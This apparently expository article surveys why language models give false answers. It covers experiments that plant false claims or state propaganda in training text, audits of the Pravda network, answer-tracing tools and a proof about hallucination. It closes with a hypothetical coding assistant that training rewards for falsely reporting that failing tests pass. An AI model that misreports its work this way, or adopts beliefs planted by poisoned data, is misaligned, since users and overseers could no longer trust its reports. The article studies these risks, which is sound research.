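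The false claims also affected answers to questions that didn't mention them. The team trained one model on documents that gave 450°F, instead of 350°F, as the standard temperature for baking cakes. They then asked it to write code for a smart oven and to estimate a bakery's equipment maintenance budget. Across the claims, most answers to such indirect questions were consistent with the false version, except where the claim was blatantly false. Telling a model that it had just been trained on something false reduced the effect only slightly. Longer reasoning hardly helped either. For example, a smaller model, Qwen3-32B, wrote that 350°F is common advice but still chose 450°F.

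When the team revised a poor set of documents to support the claim more consistently and directly, the effect grew substantially. Making the documents look more realistic increased it much less, even though some still contained placeholders such as "[Name Here]". The number of distinct documents mattered mainly for implausible claims. For plausible claims, training on 2,000 documents many times worked about as well as training on 40,000 once, with the total amount of training held constant. For one blatantly false claim, the rate of false answers fell from 80% with the larger set to 50% with the smaller one.

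The experiments show that false text can cause false answers, and which kinds of claims models learn most easily, but the doses are specific to this setup and can't be used to estimate how many web pages it takes to mislead a chatbot. The planted documents made up half of the added text and came after all the other training, and the added text contained no organized rebuttal. In pretraining, a false claim competes with everything else the corpus contains on the subject.

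A second experiment used text that a government had spread. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) further pretrained Llama 2 13B, a 13-billion-parameter model that had been trained on relatively little Chinese. They trained one version on news articles that the Chinese government had scripted, another on unscripted articles from state-controlled media on the same topics and dates, and a third on random Chinese web pages. After training on 6,400 scripted articles, the model's answers in Chinese were more favorable to the government than the original model's almost 80% of the time. The other two kinds of text had a similar but weaker effect. When the team asked whether China is an autocracy, the original model answered yes, while the version trained on scripted news answered no and cited the "people's democracy".

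Waight and colleagues measured how favorable the answers were, but a favorable answer can be true. Their experiment is good evidence that state text changes a model's answers, but it does not estimate how many answers became false.

### Do models learn which sources to trust?

Earlier work cited by Slocum and colleagues suggests that models settle conflicts in their training text partly by how often each claim appears and partly by how trustworthy its sources look. An encyclopedia might therefore sometimes outweigh a thousand forum posts that contradict it.

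*Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (2023) proposes that language models group writers with shared features into "personas". Suppose that people who cite their sources and write carefully tend to be right about both chemistry and geography. A model can predict their writing better if it groups them into one persona. It can then answer as such a writer would, even on a subject where it has read little by them. The paper reports evidence for this hypothesis from language models and from an artificial setup.

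The persona hypothesis would explain how a model trained on a mixture of truth and error can separate the two better than it could by counting how often each claim appears. It doesn't show that models can identify reliable sources, because a persona consists of features that appear in text, and a propagandist who writes like a news agency shares many of them with a real one. Personas also offer little protection when careful writers share a mistake, as they might with a medical recommendation that later research overturns.

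Slocum and colleagues tested whether the apparent credibility of a false claim affects how firmly a model adopts it. Some versions of their documents attributed the claim to real, respected people and institutions, while others attributed it to invented ones or to no identifiable source. The attribution made no difference. Replacing technical terms with everyday language weakened the documents' effect on the model in some tests, but it also made the documents more generic, so the cause is unclear.

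The result counts somewhat against the idea that models defer to authority, but it doesn't refute the persona hypothesis. All the planted documents supported the same claim, so the experiment didn't test whether the model favors a credible source over a doubtful one that contradicts it. A fairer test would plant documents on both sides of a dispute and vary which side had the better sources.

### The dispute over the Pravda network

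The most discussed real case of possible lies in training text is the Pravda network, a group of pro-Russian websites that publish in many languages. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), a paper on a language model whose developers tried to keep Russian propaganda out of their data, reports that a French government agency exposed more than 190 of these sites in February 2024. Sadeghi and Blachez (2025), in *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools*, put the network's output at 3.6 million articles in 2024.

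Sadeghi and Blachez of NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, reported that ten leading chatbots repeated the network's false claims 33% of the time. According to UNITED24 Media, a Ukrainian outlet, the audit tested 15 false claims, each in an innocent, a leading and a malign wording, for a total of 450 answers. Sadeghi and Blachez argued that the network's real audience was AI systems and not human readers. As evidence of intent, they quoted a Moscow-based American propagandist who had told Russian officials that by pushing their narratives "we can actually change worldwide AI". Other writers call this tactic "LLM grooming".

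Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, objected that NewsGuard had not published its full set of prompts or its scoring rules. They also said it had used obscure prompts designed to evade safety filters and had not distinguished answers that repeated a false claim from those that flagged it as disinformation. In April 2025 they ran their own audit from Britain and Switzerland, repeatedly putting 13 yes-or-no questions to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok. Of the 416 answers, 21 (5%) supported a false claim and 34 (8%) cited a Pravda site.

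All 34 citations of Pravda sites came in reply to narrow questions, such as whether the Pentagon supervises 13 biological weapons laboratories in Armenia. The 96 answers to three broader questions, such as whether NATO forces are fighting in Ukraine, contained none. Alyukov and colleagues concluded that the usual cause is a "data void", a topic on which reliable text is so scarce that a chatbot uses whatever it can find.

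That explanation fits the citations well, but the study's design partly guarantees the result. The team wrote its narrowest questions to match stories that only Pravda sites carried, so a chatbot that searched for them had little else to find. A propagandist would also want to publish in a data void. The team concedes that a campaign could target such gaps but thinks this one didn't, because the network mass-translates pro-Kremlin material whether or not Western media cover the same subject. A Lawfare article about NewsGuard's findings attributes some failures to falsehoods that spread without any plan to reach chatbots and others to deliberate attempts to influence them.

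The false answers are harder to explain than the citations. Only four of the 21 relied on a Pravda link. The other 17 may have come from different web pages or from training text, or the chatbots may have made them up. Alyukov and colleagues think the last explanation is unlikely, since several chatbots gave the same false answers to the same questions, but they didn't test the alternatives.

Later audits have produced very different numbers. In *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), the American broadcaster NPR worked with NewsGuard to test six chatbots on false claims from Russia, China and Iran. The chatbots debunked the claims about three-quarters of the time. The Global Disinformation Index's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) looked only at topics with little or no mainstream coverage and got far worse results from two models.

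| Audit | Questions | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Sadeghi and Blachez | 15 false claims from Pravda sites, in three wordings, one of them malign | Chatbots repeated the claim in 33% of answers |
| Alyukov and colleagues | 13 yes-or-no questions, some broad and some very narrow | Chatbots supported the claim in 5% of answers |
| NPR | 15 false claims from three countries, in a neutral and a leading wording | Chatbots failed to debunk the claim clearly in about 25% of answers |
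| GDI | Topics with little or no mainstream coverage | Models repeated contested or false claims in 70% and 71% of answers |

The scoring rules differ. For example, NPR counted muddled answers as failures, and GDI included claims that are merely contested. But the choice of questions probably matters most. Each rate describes only the questions that the researchers picked, and none of the four sets is a random sample of what people ask chatbots. Google made a similar complaint to NPR, calling the test queries "rare" and unrepresentative of normal use.

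Greene and Shapiro (2026), in *Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?*, think that past work exaggerated the problem mainly because it used too few questions. Using an automated system that can test many more, they found that leading chatbots are much less likely to repeat or cite Kremlin propaganda than earlier studies suggested, especially in answer to general questions about Ukraine. When the chatbots did give the Kremlin's version of events, they questioned it more than half the time. This result is compatible with GDI's, because a chatbot can be reliable on nearly everything people ask about a war and still fail on questions about a village that only one side's websites have written about.

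### Training text or live search?

These audits are weaker evidence about training text than the talk of grooming implies, because many of the chatbots could search the web. Sadeghi and Blachez wrote that the network was infiltrating the "retrieved data" of chatbots. The false claims in NPR's audit first appeared between December 2025 and July 2026, and the chatbots answered in mid-July, so many of them were probably too recent to be in the training text.

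A chatbot may repeat a false claim from a page it fetches after training, even if the model believes the truth or has no belief on the matter. The definitions of corpus error and corpus lie cover only the training text, so an answer copied from a fetched page counts toward R, the residual, unless the tester adds a separate term for it. A separate term is probably worth adding because the remedy is different. A developer can exclude a site from search results, as GDI proposes, without changing the model, whereas removing a false belief may require more training.

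A tester can check whether a false claim came from a fetched page by asking the same question again with search switched off. If the claim disappears, a fetched page was probably the source. If it persists, the model learned it or made it up.

Citations alone are a poor guide to whether a claim is supported. NPR reports a study of Google's AI summaries in which about one claim in nine had no support in the cited sources. *Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants* (2025) scores the credibility of the cited pages separately from whether the chatbot's statements are based on them. A model that cites an excellent source for a claim the source doesn't contain would do well on the first score and badly on the second.

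Search seems to account for some large differences between languages in the sources that AI assistants cite. Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies (2026), in *LLM grooming, measured*, collected 18,263 answers from four AI search assistants around Latvia's 2026 parliamentary election. They found that 34.6% of answers in Russian cited sources that hostile states own or influence, compared with 9.8% in English and 4.0% in Latvian. The rate did not rise before the election, and the researchers attribute the differences mainly to how the assistants retrieve pages. Because they counted citations, their figures may include answers that cite a propaganda site to debunk it.

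Search may also have contributed to a rise in false answers. NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) reports that ten chatbots repeated false claims about the news in general in 35% of answers in August 2025, up from 18% a year earlier. Over the same period, the share of questions the chatbots declined to answer fell from 31% to zero. NewsGuard connects both changes to the arrival of live search.

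Part of the rise occurred because the chatbots declined fewer questions. In 2024 they answered 69% of the questions and made false claims on 18% of all questions, so 26% of their answers contained false claims. That share then rose to 35%, about half the increase in the headline figures. Even this comparison assumes that the questions the chatbots used to decline were no harder than the rest.

Propaganda can still enter training text. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) documents Wikipedia citations to the network's sites, which are one way its claims could reach a corpus. By contrast, Morgan Wack, a researcher at the University of Zurich, told NPR that fact-checking articles may greatly improve a model's answers on these questions once they enter its training data. We would expect this from the loss formula, since each such article lowers the share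 of text that continues with the false version.

### Telling a lie from a mistake

The loss formula contains p and q but no term for why someone wrote the text. If a liar and an honest but mistaken person publish the same sentence in the same setting, training on either copy changes the model in the same way. The data doesn't record the difference between them, so a tester who has only the model can't recover it.

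Lies may still leave indirect traces. People who deceive for a living often coordinate, so their claims may appear in many near-identical copies within a short time. In the experiment by Waight and colleagues, scripted articles affected the model more strongly than unscripted ones on the same events, perhaps because their wording was more uniform or more one-sided. But honest copying can produce a similar pattern, for example when a thousand websites reprint a mistaken news agency report in good faith.

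A lie can also turn into a mistake as it spreads. SEE Check, a fact-checking outlet, describes a researcher who invented a disease to see whether AI systems would believe it existed. They did, and so apparently did other researchers, who cited it in a real medical paper. If a model learns about the disease from that paper, its answer repeats an honest mistake that began as a fabrication. Testers need a rule for classifying such cases. They could go by the claim's original author if they want to find out how much deception gets into models, or by the immediate source if they want to decide which pages to remove.

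Either way, the tester has to find out who wrote the text and what they knew. A list of untrustworthy websites is a poor substitute for this. In *SWARM* (Tonneau, Dubey and colleagues, 2026), trained coders read 2,183 search results in nine languages and marked whether each supported a recurring Russian propaganda narrative. A blocklist missed most of the pages that did, because mainstream sites carried such material as well. Waight and colleagues found the same problem in Chinese training text. Sorting the corpus by website would have missed 88% of the documents that closely matched state-coordinated media, because they didn't come from a known government or news site.

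This limits what developers can achieve by filtering. *TildeOpen LLM* removed sites under EU sanctions, including the Pravda network, from its training text. Such a filter catches the original pages but misses copies on other sites, which may be why the paper also filtered its Russian data by topic.

Reading the content helps, up to a point. The best language model that Tonneau and colleagues tried reached an F1 score of 0.73 out of 1. This score combines the share of flagged pages that supported the narrative with the share of supporting pages that the model flagged. Smaller models often mistook a page about the narrative for one that endorsed it. Even a perfect detector would find support for a claim, not intent to deceive, because a blogger who sincerely believes the story about laboratories in Armenia supports it as clearly as the person who made it up.

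Waight and colleagues could identify state-coordinated text because they had evidence from outside the corpus. Earlier research had traced 530,694 newspaper articles to government-written scripts. No such record exists for most false claims, so a tester can hope to estimate E + L, the share of answers that repeat any falsehood in the training text, more easily than E or L alone. Dividing that share between E and L is mostly guesswork without evidence about authors.

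### Tracing an answer to its source

Even E + L requires a way to connect an answer to the text that produced it. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool for this, built at the Allen Institute for AI. The tool compares a model's answer with the trillions of tokens the model was trained on.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of methods for studying how models work, describes the tool's steps. The tool splits the answer into tokens. Starting at each word, it looks for the longest run of tokens that also appears word for word in the training text. This search is fast because it uses a suffix array, an index that lists every position in the corpus in alphabetical order of the text that follows. The tool then trims matches that break off in the middle of a word and discards any that lie inside a longer match. In the review's example, a short biography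 of the singer Celine Dion yields several matches, including "Her career took off when she won the 1988".

A match proves that the words were in the training text, but not that the model got its answer from there. Many phrases are so common that they match thousands of unrelated documents, and a matching page may even contradict the answer. If a model answers that breaking a mirror brings seven years of bad luck, a search for "seven years of bad luck" will find pages that repeat the superstition, pages that mock it, and novels in which a character drops a mirror. Counting them all as support would badly overstate how much of the training text backs the superstition.

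A missing match also proves little. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code with renamed variables. OLMoTrace did well on passages of seven tokens, but on passages longer than 15 tokens it scored 30 to 45 percentage points below a rival method on a measure of how highly each tool ranked the true source. Each changed name broke the passage into short fragments that appear in many files. Paraphrasing or translating a lie would presumably cause the same problem, and the Pravda network consists largely of translations.

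*TRAK* (2023) defines a harder task, fact tracing, which means finding the training examples that cause a model to state a fact. One test gives a model extra training on a set of short abstracts and selects the questions that it answers correctly only afterward, so the extra training must have made the difference. A tracing method is then scored on whether it finds the abstracts that state the fact. The test assumes that those abstracts caused the answer, but the model might have inferred it from others. Checking this would require removing the suspected abstracts, training the model again, and seeing whether the answer changed. That is feasible for a small model and a few hundred abstracts, but developers can't retrain a large model from scratch for every doubtful answer.

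For most commercial chatbots, outsiders can't run even the first search, because the developers don't publish their training text. Waight and colleagues worked around this by giving commercial models the first ten words of 20-word phrases distinctive of Chinese state media. The models completed between 3% and almost 10% of the phrases correctly, at least as often as they completed common phrases from Chinese web pages. Messing, one of the researchers, later found that newer models complete such phrases substantially more often. A model that can finish a distinctive phrase was very probably trained on it, but the phrase may not have affected any of the model's other answers. To find out whether state media text changes a model's answers about China, the team had to train Llama 2 on more of it.

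## Why do models make up answers when the training text gives none?

Some false answers have no source in the training text. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) asked three chatbots what the abbreviation PGGB stands for. ChatGPT suggested "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", Claude named an investment fund, and DeepSeek answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy". All three were wrong, and since no two agreed, the chatbots were probably making up answers rather than repeating a mistake from the training text.

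The article is the journal version of *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. Its main result is a proof that a pretrained model will make errors even if its training text contains none. When corpus errors and corpus lies are zero, the model still confabulates, and models poorly suited to a task still make residual errors. Kalai and colleagues expect real error rates to be higher because real training text contains falsehoods.

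### From judging statements to writing them

The proof connects two tasks, writing true statements and judging whether a statement is true. A language model can do both because it assigns a probability to every possible text. To judge a text, we count it as true if the model gives it a probability above some cutoff. Kalai and colleagues prove that a model that judges badly by this method must also write falsehoods, unless its probabilities are wrong in a particular way.

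A finite set of plausible texts, such as all statements that give somebody's birthday, contains v valid texts and w wrong ones (|V| and |E| in the article). Text x has probability p(x) in the source from which the developer draws the training text, and probability q(x) under the model. A model with q equal to p would make no errors, because p is zero for every wrong text. But the developer has only a finite sample from the source, so the model has to estimate p.

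In the judging task, which Kalai and colleagues call Is-It-Valid, an examiner tosses a coin. On heads, the examiner shows the model a text drawn from p, which is always valid. On tails, the examiner shows it one of the w wrong texts, chosen uniformly at random. The model accepts the text if q(x) is above 1/w and rejects it otherwise. The share of these verdicts that are mistaken is err_iiv, and the probability that the model writes a wrong text is err.

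The model accepts a wrong text only if it writes that text with a probability above the cutoff of 1/w. Each wrong text makes up 1/(2w) of the examiner's questions. Wrong texts above the cutoff therefore add at least twice as much to err as to err_iiv.

Now suppose the model rejects a valid text. Let p_low be the share of the source that lies at or below the cutoff. The examiner shows valid texts half the time, so these mistakes add p_low/2 to err_iiv. Let q_low be the total probability that the model gives to texts at or below the cutoff, and δ the gap between q_low and p_low. Then q_low is at least p_low − δ. Some of q_low may belong to valid texts, but there are at most v of them and each has a probability of at most 1/w, so together they account for at most v/w. The rest is error, which means that wrong texts below the cutoff add at least p_low − v/w − δ to err. Adding the two parts gives

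err ≥ 2·err_iiv − v/w − δ

For example, suppose the source contains a retired postman's birthday but the training sample doesn't. Of the 365 possible dates, 364 are wrong. A model with no information gives each date a probability of 1/365, just under the cutoff of 1/364, so it rejects every date, including the right one. Its verdicts are wrong half the time, and δ is zero because the source and the model both put all their probability on dates below the cutoff. The bound is then 2 × ½ − 1/364, or 99.73%. The model's actual error rate is 364/365, which is also 99.73%.

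### Why pretraining keeps δ small

The gap δ measures miscalibration, a mismatch between a model's probabilities and actual frequencies. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days for which the forecast was 30%. A small δ is a weaker requirement than full calibration, because δ compares the model with the source at only one cutoff. Even a model that has learned nothing and gives every plausible text the same probability has a δ of zero.

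Pretraining tends to make δ small because any gap leaves an easy way to reduce the loss. Suppose texts above the cutoff make up 80% of the source but the model gives them only 70% of its probability, so δ is 0.1. Multiply the probability of each of these texts by a factor s slightly above 1, and shrink all the probabilities so that they still add up to 1. At s = 1, the slope of the loss is

d(loss)/ds = 0.7 − 0.8 = −0.1

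so a small increase in s lowers the loss. The slope is zero only when the two shares are equal. As long as the model is flexible enough to make such adjustments, training should remove most of the gap.

Some direct evidence for this comes from OpenAI's results for GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, which Kalai and colleagues reproduce in the preprint. The model was well calibrated after pretraining but less so after reinforcement learning, a kind of post-training that uses rewards. The theorem therefore predicts errors for pretrained models much more firmly than for finished chatbots.

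### Facts that appear only once

To get a number from the bound, we need err_iiv, which is hard to observe for a real model. But for facts that follow no pattern, we can get a number by counting.

Suppose a birdwatcher records 100 birds, and 20 of them belong to species that appear only once in the notebook. The chance that the next bird belongs to a species not yet in the notebook is then about 20%. This is because a record picked at random from the 100 has a 20% chance of belonging to a species that is missing from the other 99. The next bird is almost the same case, except that it is compared with 100 records instead of 99. Statisticians call the total probability of everything not yet seen the missing mass, and this way of estimating it is the Good-Turing method, named after I. J. Good and Alan Turing.

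Kalai and colleagues apply the method to facts in training text. Their singleton rate is the number of facts that appear exactly once, divided by the number of training examples. They assume that each correct answer is random and independent of the others, which is roughly true of birthdays.

The supplement to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* explains how the singleton rate leads to an error rate. Since other people's birthdays reveal nothing about the missing ones, we can imagine that somebody chooses the missing birthdays at random after training has finished. The model's verdicts on them will then be wrong half the time on average, whatever the model has learned. The missing mass therefore adds half its size to err_iiv, and the factor of 2 in the bound restores the other half. With N training examples, a singleton rate of s and w wrong answers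 to each question, the result is

err ≥ s − 2/w − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

with a probability of at least 99%. The second term contains a 2 because two replies are valid, the right answer and an abstention. The third allows for chance in which facts the training text happens to include.

Suppose a training text contains 100 million statements of birthdays, and 20 million of them concern people whose birthday appears nowhere else in it. Then

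err ≥ 0.20 − 2/364 − (35 + 6 ln 100,000,000)/10,000 − δ ≈ 0.20 − 0.005 − 0.015 − δ = 0.18 − δ

If people ask about birthdays as often as the training text mentions them, a calibrated model will give a false birthday in at least 18% of its replies. With only 10,000 statements, the third term would be 0.90 and the bound would be useless.

The bound is also close to the best possible. Kalai and colleagues describe a simple calibrated model that memorizes every birthday it has seen and guesses at random for the rest. In this example, its error rate would be at most 20.1%.

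### How arbitrary are real facts?

Many facts are less random than birthdays. A model that has never read what language a person speaks can often guess it from the person's birthplace. It will judge claims about such facts correctly more than half the time, so the singleton rate will overstate its errors. The general bound still holds because it does not assume that facts are independent, but it requires err_iiv, which we can no longer get by counting singletons.

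The singleton rate is also of little use for questions with few possible answers. If only one wrong answer is plausible, the term 2/w equals 2, so the bound is far below zero. Kalai and colleagues have a separate theorem for multiple-choice questions that doesn't use the singleton rate.

The Good-Turing method assumes that training examples are independent draws, but websites copy one another. Suppose three websites publish every obituary. No birthday in an obituary would then appear exactly once, so the singleton rate for these birthdays would be zero. Yet the training text would still lack the birthdays of people whose obituaries the developer didn't collect.

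Models can also make up answers when the singleton rate is low. For example, they have often invented references, even though a publication usually appears in several places, such as the author's CV, the author's website and other people's references. Kalai and colleagues suggest that the cause may be the model, since a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does. In such cases the training text contains the fact, but the model fails to retain it. If the model then has no stable belief about the title, the false reference is still a confabulation, and collecting more text may not fix it.

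### Experiments with rare facts

In *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, Miao and Kearns (2025) tested the theory by controlling how often each fact appeared in training. They began with bigram models, which predict each item from only the one before it. They trained each model on 10,000 statements, each listing an actor, a co-star, a movie, its director, its genre and its year. As the share of facts that appeared only once rose from 0% to 100%, the share of the model's generated statements that were false rose from about 0% to about 50%. The error rate rose only half as fast as the share of facts that appeared once, but this still fits the bound because miscalibration also increased.

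Miao and Kearns then further trained four small neural language models on made-up biographies. The share of facts that appeared only once ranged from 15.5% to 99.8%, and models trained on fewer such facts invented less. They also tried to lower the error rate by deliberately miscalibrating the models, repeating 5% of the biographies ten times late in training. This cut the rate of invention in T5-Small by roughly 40%. In two GPT-2 models, late repetition increased invention, but repetition at the start of training reduced it by 8% to 10%.

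These results support the direction of the theory's predictions more than their exact numbers. The strength of the relationship varied so much between models and datasets that Miao and Kearns didn't try to fit a precise formula. All four neural models are also small and old by current standards.

The 40% reduction is less useful than it sounds. Miao and Kearns measured how much a model invented when it wrote biographies without being asked about anyone in particular, and they think repetition worked by making the model favor the facts it had learned best. Favoring those facts wouldn't help a user who asks about one specific person. When the researchers prompted T5-Small for particular facts, its accuracy stayed about the same after the intervention, while the accuracy of the ordinary version slowly improved.

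### Saying "I don't know"

The theorem allows a model to avoid inventing answers by abstaining. Suppose the model always replies "I don't know" when asked about the postman's birthday. This reply is valid, so err is zero. The model puts all its probability on this reply, which is above the cutoff, while the source, which always gives the date, puts all of its probability below it. The gap δ is then 1, which cancels the rest of the bound. Pretraining would penalize this model heavily, because it gives no probability to the dates in the text.

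In the preprint, Kalai and colleagues describe an even simpler case, a system that answers from a database of questions and answers and a calculator, and replies "I don't know" to anything else. It never invents an answer, but it would predict ordinary text very poorly. They conclude that invention is inevitable only for pretrained models that match their training text well. In a summary for OpenAI, they also reject the common claim that hallucinations are inevitable, since a model can abstain when it is uncertain.

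Language models can give far fewer wrong answers if they decline more questions. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini declined 2.6% of the questions and answered 76.8% wrongly, while its GPT-5-mini declined 63.2% and answered 20.8% wrongly. GPT-5-mini also gave fewer right answers, 16.0% compared with 20.6%. Kalai and colleagues argue that tests that reward guessing discourage developers from accepting this loss in exchange for fewer errors.

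Adding examples of abstention to the training text would not solve the problem. Suppose 30% of the source's statements about obscure people's birthdays are "I don't know." Asked about a person who didn't appear in its training text, the simple calibrated model described above would abstain 30% of the time and guess the other 70%. It would match the rate at which writers admit ignorance, when it should abstain whenever it hasn't learned the answer. Post-training can teach this only if something inside the model distinguishes what it has learned from what it hasn't.

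### Recognizing a name

A language model's internal state at each token is a long list of numbers. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, used sparse autoencoders, separate networks that break such a list into a few components from a large learned set. Some of these components indicated whether the model recognized an entity, such as an athlete or a movie, as one it could recall facts about.

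The team adjusted the components to test whether they affected the answers. Depending on the adjustment, a model refused to answer questions about known entities or invented details about unknown ones that it would otherwise have declined to discuss. The team had trained the autoencoders on a pretrained model, but the components also controlled refusals in the chatbot made from it. The team suggests that post-training reused an existing mechanism. If so, pretraining can produce an internal signal that the model lacks information, even though it doesn't train the model to say so.

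A signal based on names could easily misfire. Adam Kalai's name, for example, may register as known to DeepSeek-V3 although the model has not learned his birthday. The signal would then favor an answer when the model should abstain. This would explain why chatbots invent details about moderately well-known people. The experiment shows that changing the signal can cause inventions, but it doesn't establish how often such misfires cause them in ordinary use, where inventions may have other causes.

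### Ignorance and error despite knowledge

A model that gives a wrong answer may not know the right one, or may know it and still get the question wrong. In *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations*, Simhi, Herzig and colleagues (2024) separated these two cases for three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They asked each model every trivia question six times, once choosing the most probable token at each step and five times with some randomness. They counted a fact as known if all six answers were right and unknown if none was, and set aside the rest.

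They then asked the questions with known answers again after changing the prompt. One version told the model to be entirely factual and precise. Another put the question in a story about two students, with a few spelling mistakes. A third, harsher version began with three false answers to other questions. Between 4% and 24% of the answers were now wrong, depending on the model, the questions and the prompt. Even the request for accuracy caused errors. Llama 3.1 normally gave the polar bear as Greenland's national animal but switched to the Arctic fox when the prompt asked for factual answers.

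The distinction between known and unknown facts matters for choosing a remedy. When the team added an instruction to be factual regardless of any problems in the text, the models corrected between 9% and 51% of their errors on known facts but at most 3.2% of those on unknown facts. Part of this gap comes from how the facts were selected, since a model that had failed six times out of six was unlikely to succeed on the seventh. A later paper, *HACK* (Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025), instead adjusted the models' internal states to favor correct answers, which reduced errors by up to 22% on known facts and by less than 8% on unknown facts.

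If a model gives the right answer six times out of six, it has a stable belief, so a later wrong answer is not a confabulation. It is a residual error unless training rewarded the false statement. Errors on unknown facts are more mixed, because a model that gets a question wrong six times may be guessing or may have learned the wrong answer from its training text. The 2024 study's scoring can also misclassify answers, because it looked for an exact match with the answer key within the first five tokens.

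The *HACK* paper adds a second dimension, the model's certainty, which the researchers can estimate from the probabilities the model assigns to its answers. The paper's four groups correspond roughly to the proposed decomposition, as follows.

| | Low certainty | High certainty |
|---|---|---|
| The model can give the right answer | Residual error | Residual error or training-induced deception |
| The model can't give the right answer | Confabulation that varies between tries | Corpus error, corpus lie, or an invention that stays the same |

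### Associations that override the prompt

A strong association can also lead a model away from an answer that it could have worked out. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Hu, Tong and colleagues, 2026) reports that when asked whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 meters away, many models recommend walking, although you can't wash a car left at home. The paper suggests that such errors occur because training text so often connects short distances with walking.

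In Hu and colleagues' formal account, a prompt activates two competing lines of reasoning, one that takes the decisive detail into account and one that follows a shortcut. The model follows the shortcut if it was common enough in the training text. This conclusion depends heavily on the assumption that the rest of the prompt doesn't change how plausible one line is relative to the other. Hu and colleagues say that this assumption covers a special case and that stronger evidence in the prompt can reverse the result.

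The main experiment used 2,925 questions about pairs of similar scientists. Each question described a scientist in terms that fitted both, then added a fact that ruled one out. Models from four companies chose the wrong scientist in 2.5% to 37.2% of cases. When the prompt included both scientists' profiles, the highest error rate fell to 3.4%, and six of the eight model settings made no errors.

The team also asked the models two separate questions about the facts needed to decide each case. Claude Sonnet 4.6, with little time to reason, chose the wrong scientist 23.9% of the time, and in 61% of those cases it had answered both questions correctly. Across all the models, at most 5.5% of the errors were cases where the model got both questions wrong. Simple ignorance therefore doesn't explain most of these errors, and further training on the missing facts would probably do little to prevent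 them.

The evidence that frequency is the cause is weaker. Hu and colleagues could not measure how often the associations appeared in the training text, because the developers keep it private. They tested whether models simply prefer famous names, measuring fame by the length, traffic and links of each scientist's Wikipedia page. Contrary to that prediction, every model made fewer errors when the wrong candidate was more famous. The team concludes that the shortcuts must involve specific associations, such as one between a person and a prize. That would explain the result, but the experiment did not test it.

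### Inventions that stay the same

Asking a question several times won't expose a confabulation if the model invents the same answer every time. The theory doesn't predict this for a calibrated pretrained model, which would spread its guesses about an unknown birthday over all 365 dates. But post-training can disturb calibration, and the resulting chatbot may put most of its probability on one guess.

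Some errors are certainly stable. In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) looked at questions that models could answer correctly but got wrong after a harmless change to the prompt. In 10% to 40% of these errors, the model's certainty was above the level that best separated right answers from wrong ones. Post-trained models were often more certain of their errors. In one test, about 20% of errors had a certainty of at least 0.5 for a pretrained Mistral model and at least 0.9 for its post-trained version.

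The same confident errors also tended to recur in different settings. Llama's confident errors on one set of trivia questions overlapped by 27% between two prompts, compared with about 4% for randomly chosen errors. These models had the right answers, so the errors were not confabulations, but they show that a wrong answer can be confident and repeatable without any false belief behind it.

Detectors that look for variation among a model's answers do badly on such errors. Hu and colleagues tried the method of Farquhar and colleagues on a Llama model's answers about the scientists, and it scored 0.53, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Farquhar and colleagues designed the method only for arbitrary errors, so this result shows a limit on its use more than a failure.

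An experiment by Kalai and colleagues gives a rough idea of how many errors larger models repeat when asked the same question twice. They had each of four models answer every SimpleQA question twice, judge whether its two answers agreed, and abstain if they didn't. The error rates below are each model's accuracy minus its published net score (right answers minus wrong ones).

| Model | Wrong answers without the check | Wrong answers with the check |
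|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 28% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 44% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 47% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30% | 20% |

For three of the models, about a third of the wrong answers survived, and for Claude Opus 4.5 about two-thirds did. Not all of these are stable inventions. Some may be mistakes learned from the training text, and others may have survived because the model judged two different answers to be the same. Two tries are also a weak test, since a model that chooses between two wrong answers at random will repeat its answer half the time.

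A stable invention counts as a belief under the working definition, so it looks like something the model read. To find out how common such inventions are, a tester could make up random names, check that they don't appear on the web, and ask the model for each person's birthday many times in different words. No text gives these birthdays, so any date the model supplies is an invention, and the tester could measure how often the date stays the same. The rate might be different for real people whose names the model recognizes.

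## How does training lead a model to say what it does not believe?

Suppose a coding assistant runs a program's 40 tests and three fail. It can report the failures or tell the user that everything works. If users give a thumbs up to good news without checking it, and the developer trains the model on those ratings, training will favor the false report. The assistant has seen the test results, so its belief B is correct, but its statement S contradicts B.

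Training can lead a model to say what it does not believe even if the developer doesn't intend it. A common form of post-training is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare or rate a model's replies, and the developer trains a second program, the reward model, to predict their judgments. The developer then trains the main model further to make high-scoring replies more likely. For programming and math, the reward often comes from an automatic check instead, such as whether the code passes tests. Correct replies usually score better, so this training often makes models more accurate. But the score depends on how good a reply looks to the rater or checker, and some false replies look better than true ones.

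### When a false claim pays

Let h be the reward for honestly admitting a failure, a the reward for a false claim of success that the rater believes, and c the penalty for one that the rater catches. If the rater catches a share d of false claims, a false claim earns on average

(1 − d)a − dc

which is more than h when

d < (a − h) / (a + c)

With a = 1, h = 0.2 and c = 0.5, the threshold is 0.8/1.5, or about 53%. If the rater catches 30% of false claims, a false claim receives an average reward of 0.70 − 0.15 = 0.55, almost three times as much as the admission. If the rater catches 60%, the average reward falls to 0.40 − 0.30 = 0.10, half as much as the admission.

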